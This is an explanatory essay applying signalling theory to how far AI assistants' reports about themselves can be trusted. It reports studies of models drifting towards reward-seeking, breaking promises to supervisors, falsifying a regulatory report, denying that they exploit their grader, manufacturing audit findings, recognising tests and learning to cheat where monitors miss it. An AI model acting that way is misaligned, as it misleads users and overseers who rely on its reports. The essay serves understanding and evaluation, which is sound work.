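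This may not be introspection in the strict sense. The weights were added to a model that had already learned the quirks, so they could have detected a population figure in brackets from the text of the answer, without any access to why the model had put it there. Results from two versions in which the weights had to work from the original model's internal states, exactly as it had produced them, also count against strict introspection. This setup should have suited introspection best, but one version flagged only 78.0% of the affected answers and 8.5% of the unaffected ones, and the second flagged 96.6% and 22.0%. The restriction also limited what the weights could learn, so the comparison isn't decisive.

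When this assumption fails, an assistant's denials lose more credibility than its admissions, because an assistant that doesn't know it made an error will sincerely deny it.

### Preferences that move during training

The theory assumes that a sender's bias stays the same over time. A language model's preferences, so far as it has any, come from *reinforcement learning*, in which a grader scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by the evaluation group Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined whose side a model takes as this training continues.

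Asking the model wouldn't settle the question, because it might recognise the test and give the answer it thinks the testers want. The researchers changed its beliefs instead:

1. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader prefers one thing and another authority prefers the opposite. In one set, for example, the grader likes single quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership likes double ones.
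2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and compared their choices. A model that ignores the grader's wishes shouldn't favour the grader's style in both cases.

They did this at four stages of a training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and (fictional) EU law. Its choices between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so it wasn't just becoming more responsive to documents in general.

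Quotation marks are harmless, but another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then couldn't finish its task without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Taught that the grader rewards finishing the task | Taught that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

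In both columns, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference. The later model was more honest than the earlier one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and much less honest otherwise. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

These versions of o3 had no safety training, and patients never used them. The trend was also mixed on two of the four main sets of coding tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training. The attempt didn't find the effect. One student project on another model doesn't refute the o3 result, but it is a reason not to assume that every assistant has drifted the same way.

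Preferences can also drift when the grader neither rewards nor penalizes them. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that such changes follow the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait spreads through a population. If training doesn't change which answers have the trait, the trait's average level changes by the covariance between having the trait and the factor by which training multiplies an answer's probability.

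In an invented example, a model writes 100 answers about a harmless rash, and the grader checks only the diagnosis, not the tone. Thirty of the 50 correct answers and 10 of the 50 wrong ones have a reassuring tone. A training step makes each correct answer 1.1 times as likely and each wrong one 0.9 times as likely. The share of reassuring answers rises from 40% to (30 × 1.1 + 10 × 0.9)/100 = 42%. Whether the model also reassures people with dangerous rashes depends on how the habit generalises.

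Soubki and colleagues saw something similar in a very small model trained on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question had four options and came with a suggestion from "another person", and only correct answers earned reward. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time, the effect stayed near zero. This is probably because a suggestion that is right half the time beats a blind guess, which is right a quarter of the time. Patients are often right about their minor ailments, so rewarding an assistant only for correct diagnoses could still teach it to agree with patients.

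The Price equation accounts for a change after it has happened but doesn't forecast one. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) has the related aim of measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. Its framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches the same conclusion with a toy model. Suppose training consists of 1,000 tasks. If they are all alike, a habit that suits them gets 1,000 chances to earn reward, as many as the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards. If they are split evenly into 50 kinds that each need a different habit, each habit gets 20 chances, while the general strategy still gets 1,000. In the toy model, enough variety lets reward-seeking win even if it is very rare at the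 start.

Training can also move preferences towards honesty. OpenAI has trained models on realistic conversations, some about health, to reinforce traits such as truthfulness and humility about what they know. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the core result on one open model but got much weaker results on others. Training can therefore raise or lower an assistant's credibility, depending on what the grader rewards. Either way, evidence about an earlier version of an assistant may not apply to the current one.

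### Strategy or habit

Crawford and Sobel's sender works out how the receiver will respond and chooses a message accordingly. A language model might instead repeat whatever earned reward in training, without considering the listener. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-hacking from reward-seeking, which people often confuse. *Reward-hacking* means doing something that the designers didn't intend but that earns high reward. *Reward-seeking* means reasoning about what would earn reward and acting on the conclusion. A program that learned to spin a boat in circles to score points was reward-hacking but not reward-seeking, because it had no concept of reward. A model that could cheat but doesn't, because it reasons that the grader would notice, is reward-seeking without reward-hacking.

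Habitual exaggeration is better for a receiver than strategic exaggeration, because a developer who has measured it can keep subtracting it. A strategic sender would respond to this correction by exaggerating more. The language models that simply added their bias to the truth in the laboratory game seemed to exaggerate out of habit.

The o3 results are evidence that strategy is replacing habit, at least in that model. The late version's rate of promise-breaking differed by 78 percentage points between the two beliefs about its grader, compared with 16 points for the early version. A fixed habit wouldn't change because the model had read that its grader prefers honesty. On tests designed to provoke such behaviour, Højmark and colleagues found that two versions of o3 wrote about their grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took an action aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Since the actions were more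 common than the mentions, reading a model's reasoning doesn't catch every case.

This assumption may therefore become more realistic as training continues. But a reward-seeking model anticipates the reaction of the grader rather than the patient, and a conversation with a patient may have no grader. The model's behavior then depends on who it treats as the judge of its answer, and the theory cannot predict who that will be.

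### A bias the patient doesn't know

The patient can calculate that "I'm confident" deserves reliance of 0.65 only if the patient knows that the assistant's bias is 0.1 and the assistant knows that the patient knows this. Hardly any patient could say how large the bias is, or even which direction it runs in. On the medical exam questions described earlier, GPT-3.5 overstated its accuracy and GPT-4o understated its own, so discounting both models' estimates would have made GPT-4o's less accurate.

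A patient who doesn't know the assistant's bias isn't always worse off. Suppose the patient takes the assistant's number literally, so the assistant states the true chance of being right plus its bias, capped at 100%. The table compares this patient's expected loss with that of a patient who knows the bias and reaches the best equilibrium.

| Bias | Takes the number literally | Knows the bias | Ignores the assistant's confidence |
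|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.035 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.072 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 0.4 | 0.117 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

A patient who takes every answer literally relies on it slightly too much but can still tell good answers from bad. If patients instead discount the answers to correct for bias, exact reporting breaks down, as described earlier. But when the bias is above about a third, taking the number literally is worse than ignoring it. Uncertainty about the bias also increases the literal patient's expected loss, even when the average bias is the same. The loss is 0.059 if the bias is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4, compared with 0.035 if it is always 0.2.

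Calvano and colleagues assume a receiver who always knows the sender's current policy, which they call an extreme case. They have in mind something like an Airbnb host, who gets a suggested price every day and can see what happens after following it. A patient who asks about a mole gets far less feedback.

Developers can measure the bias, though with effort and some error. Højmark and colleagues had to train 36 copies for each stage of o3. They tested their method on models they had trained to please a known authority, and it usually identified the right authority. But for a model trained to please users, the method pointed slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. They attribute this to the model's training rather than the method. An outsider testing a new model wouldn't know whether such a result came from the training or the method.

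This failure gives patients a reason to believe large claims less, because they can't rule out a large bias. But it matters much less than the theory implies for small differences in an assistant's stated confidence.

### A receiver who can rebuild the sender

The theory assumes that a doctor can respond to a patient's report but can't make a different patient, whereas a developer can do something close to that with an AI assistant.

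| Way of checking the assistant | Developer | Patient |
|---|---|---|
| Run it again | Thousands of times, changing one detail of the case each time | A few times, in new conversations |
| Change what it believes | Train copies on opposite claims and compare them | No |
| Look inside it | Measure internal activity, and alter it to see what happens | No |
| Change its incentives | Retrain it with a different grader | No, but the patient can switch to another assistant |

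Examining models' internal activity has revealed things that their written output left out. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's findings on two of its models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was taking a grader into account, although the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed what the model did and lowered its reward in training. The second result is stronger evidence because it shows that the representation affected behaviour.

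Developers also use AI auditors, which question a new model at length to find hidden behaviour. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a small Claude model to do this, using target models with secret instructions. Its audits scored 72.7 for quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6, and it very rarely accused a harmless model. The paper also cites a recent benchmark on which deployed auditing systems largely failed against models trained to resist them.

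Test results can be misleading if the model recognises that it is being tested. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, GPT-5.5 classified a conflict between the user's and the grader's preferences as a test, and therefore wrote its code the way the user preferred. Varying the prompt is then less informative than it seems, because the model may classify every variation as a test.

Even so, this failure makes an assistant's reports considerably more credible to its developer, who doesn't have to take the bias as given. The patient benefits only if the developer acts on its findings and describes them accurately.

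### Reports that change the reporter

A patient in Crawford and Sobel's model has the same preferences after reporting severe pain as before. But if a developer rewards an AI model for what it reports about itself, the next version will report differently, whether or not its other behavior changes.

Dietz and colleagues' model is the clearest case. Training it in denial changed only its reports. It stopped admitting that it exploited its grader, but continued to do so. A developer who rewarded "I found no problems" could produce the same result by accident and would see it as progress.

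Training can also teach a system to raise false alarms. Rosu and Wang at first rewarded their auditor for findings that looked concerning, and it learned to manufacture them. A second reward, for identifying a planted behaviour, led it to report conclusions it hadn't established. It did better when a judge compared two audits of the same model, and when half the training consisted of checking that it didn't flag harmless models. So an alarming report is no more trustworthy than a reassuring one if the system was rewarded for raising alarm.

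*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* put models into four games, each with a hidden loophole, one of which involved self-evaluation. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer shows an unwanted trait, but a penalty can apply only to cases that somebody detects. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, warn that penalising the cheating a monitor catches can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. They instead let the model learn from the detected cheating, but confine that learning to a set of weights that they delete afterwards. In their experiments, this also removed some cheating that the monitor had missed. They used small models and simple monitors, so the method may not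 work as well on a commercial assistant.

Of the six failures, this one damages credibility the most, because it can make a report uninformative without any sign in the wording. Confession training uses a separate honesty reward to try to prevent this.

### What the theory still gets right

The theory is still useful for AI systems. Its central question is whether the sender would gain by making the same claim if it were false. We can answer that by looking at who gains from the claim and what training rewarded, even if the sender has no mind. An assistant's "you can skip the doctor" deserves more suspicion than its "I don't know", because users hope to hear the first, while the second rarely pleases anyone. In laboratory experiments with people and with language models, messages also became less informative as bias grew, as the theory predicts.

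Human senders break the same assumptions. People with insomnia misjudge how long they slept, and the volunteer who described a "terrible headache" didn't know which symptom mattered. The same person may exaggerate to a triage doctor and be candid in a diary. Many people tell the truth when lying would benefit them, and doctors have to guess how much a stranger is exaggerating. Receivers also train their senders, as when patients learn which phrases get an appointment. Economists have found the model useful despite these failures, so it would be odd to require a closer fit for software.

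Patients and AI assistants differ in two ways, though. First, patients' biases vary from person to person, so some of their errors cancel out across many people, whereas every copy of an assistant has the same training. An OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter its users reached a huge number of people within days. Second, a doctor who doubts a patient's report can draw on years of seeing patients and on having been in pain, but nobody has comparable experience of being a language model.

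The theory is therefore more useful for finding the direction of an assistant's bias than for predicting what the assistant will say. The exact figures, such as two grades of confidence for a bias of 0.1, apply only if the assumptions behind them hold.

### "No errors this week"

Suppose an assistant answers 20 questions a week for a patient who takes several medicines, and ends each week with a summary. This week's summary reads "No errors this week". In this invented case, 1% of answers contain an error, independently of each other. In 30% of the weeks with an error, the assistant notices and admits it, and it never reports an error it didn't make.

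Before reading the summary, the patient could put the chance of an error-free week at 0.99²⁰, or 82%. The summary raises this to 87%, unless training has taught the assistant never to admit errors, in which case the chance stays at 82%. The wording is the same either way, so the patient can't tell which kind of assistant wrote it, and the summary adds at most five percentage points. It means roughly that the assistant noticed nothing wrong. If one of the week's answers concerned a dose, asking a pharmacist about that answer will help more than rereading the summary. If the summary did admit an error, the patient would have good reason to act on it.

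The developer receives the same kind of summary from 10,000 patients' assistants. At these rates, about 1,820 of the assistants had a week with an error and about 550 admitted it, so the developer knows that well over a thousand of the "no errors" summaries are false, but not which ones. Suppose the developer then releases an update, and only 100 assistants admit an error. Either the assistant makes fewer errors or it admits fewer of them. The developer can't tell which from the summaries alone, but a pharmacist could find out by checking 200 randomly chosen "no errors" weeks.

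| Situation | Weeks with an error, out of 200 reported as having none |
|---|---|
| Before the update | About 27 |
| After it, if the assistant makes fewer errors | About 5 |
| After it, if the assistant only admits fewer | About 35 |

The developer can also plant 50 known mistakes in old records, mix these with records that contain none, and ask the assistant to review them. This gives a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, which no number of weekly summaries can provide. The developer should keep the number of admitted errors out of the assistant's rewards, because a penalty for each admission would train the assistant towards the behaviour in the last row of the table.

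If the checks confirm the rates above, the developer could replace the summary with a more useful one: "I noticed no errors, but I miss about seven in ten of the weeks that contain one." The patient would still have to trust the developer for that figure, unless someone independent had measured it.
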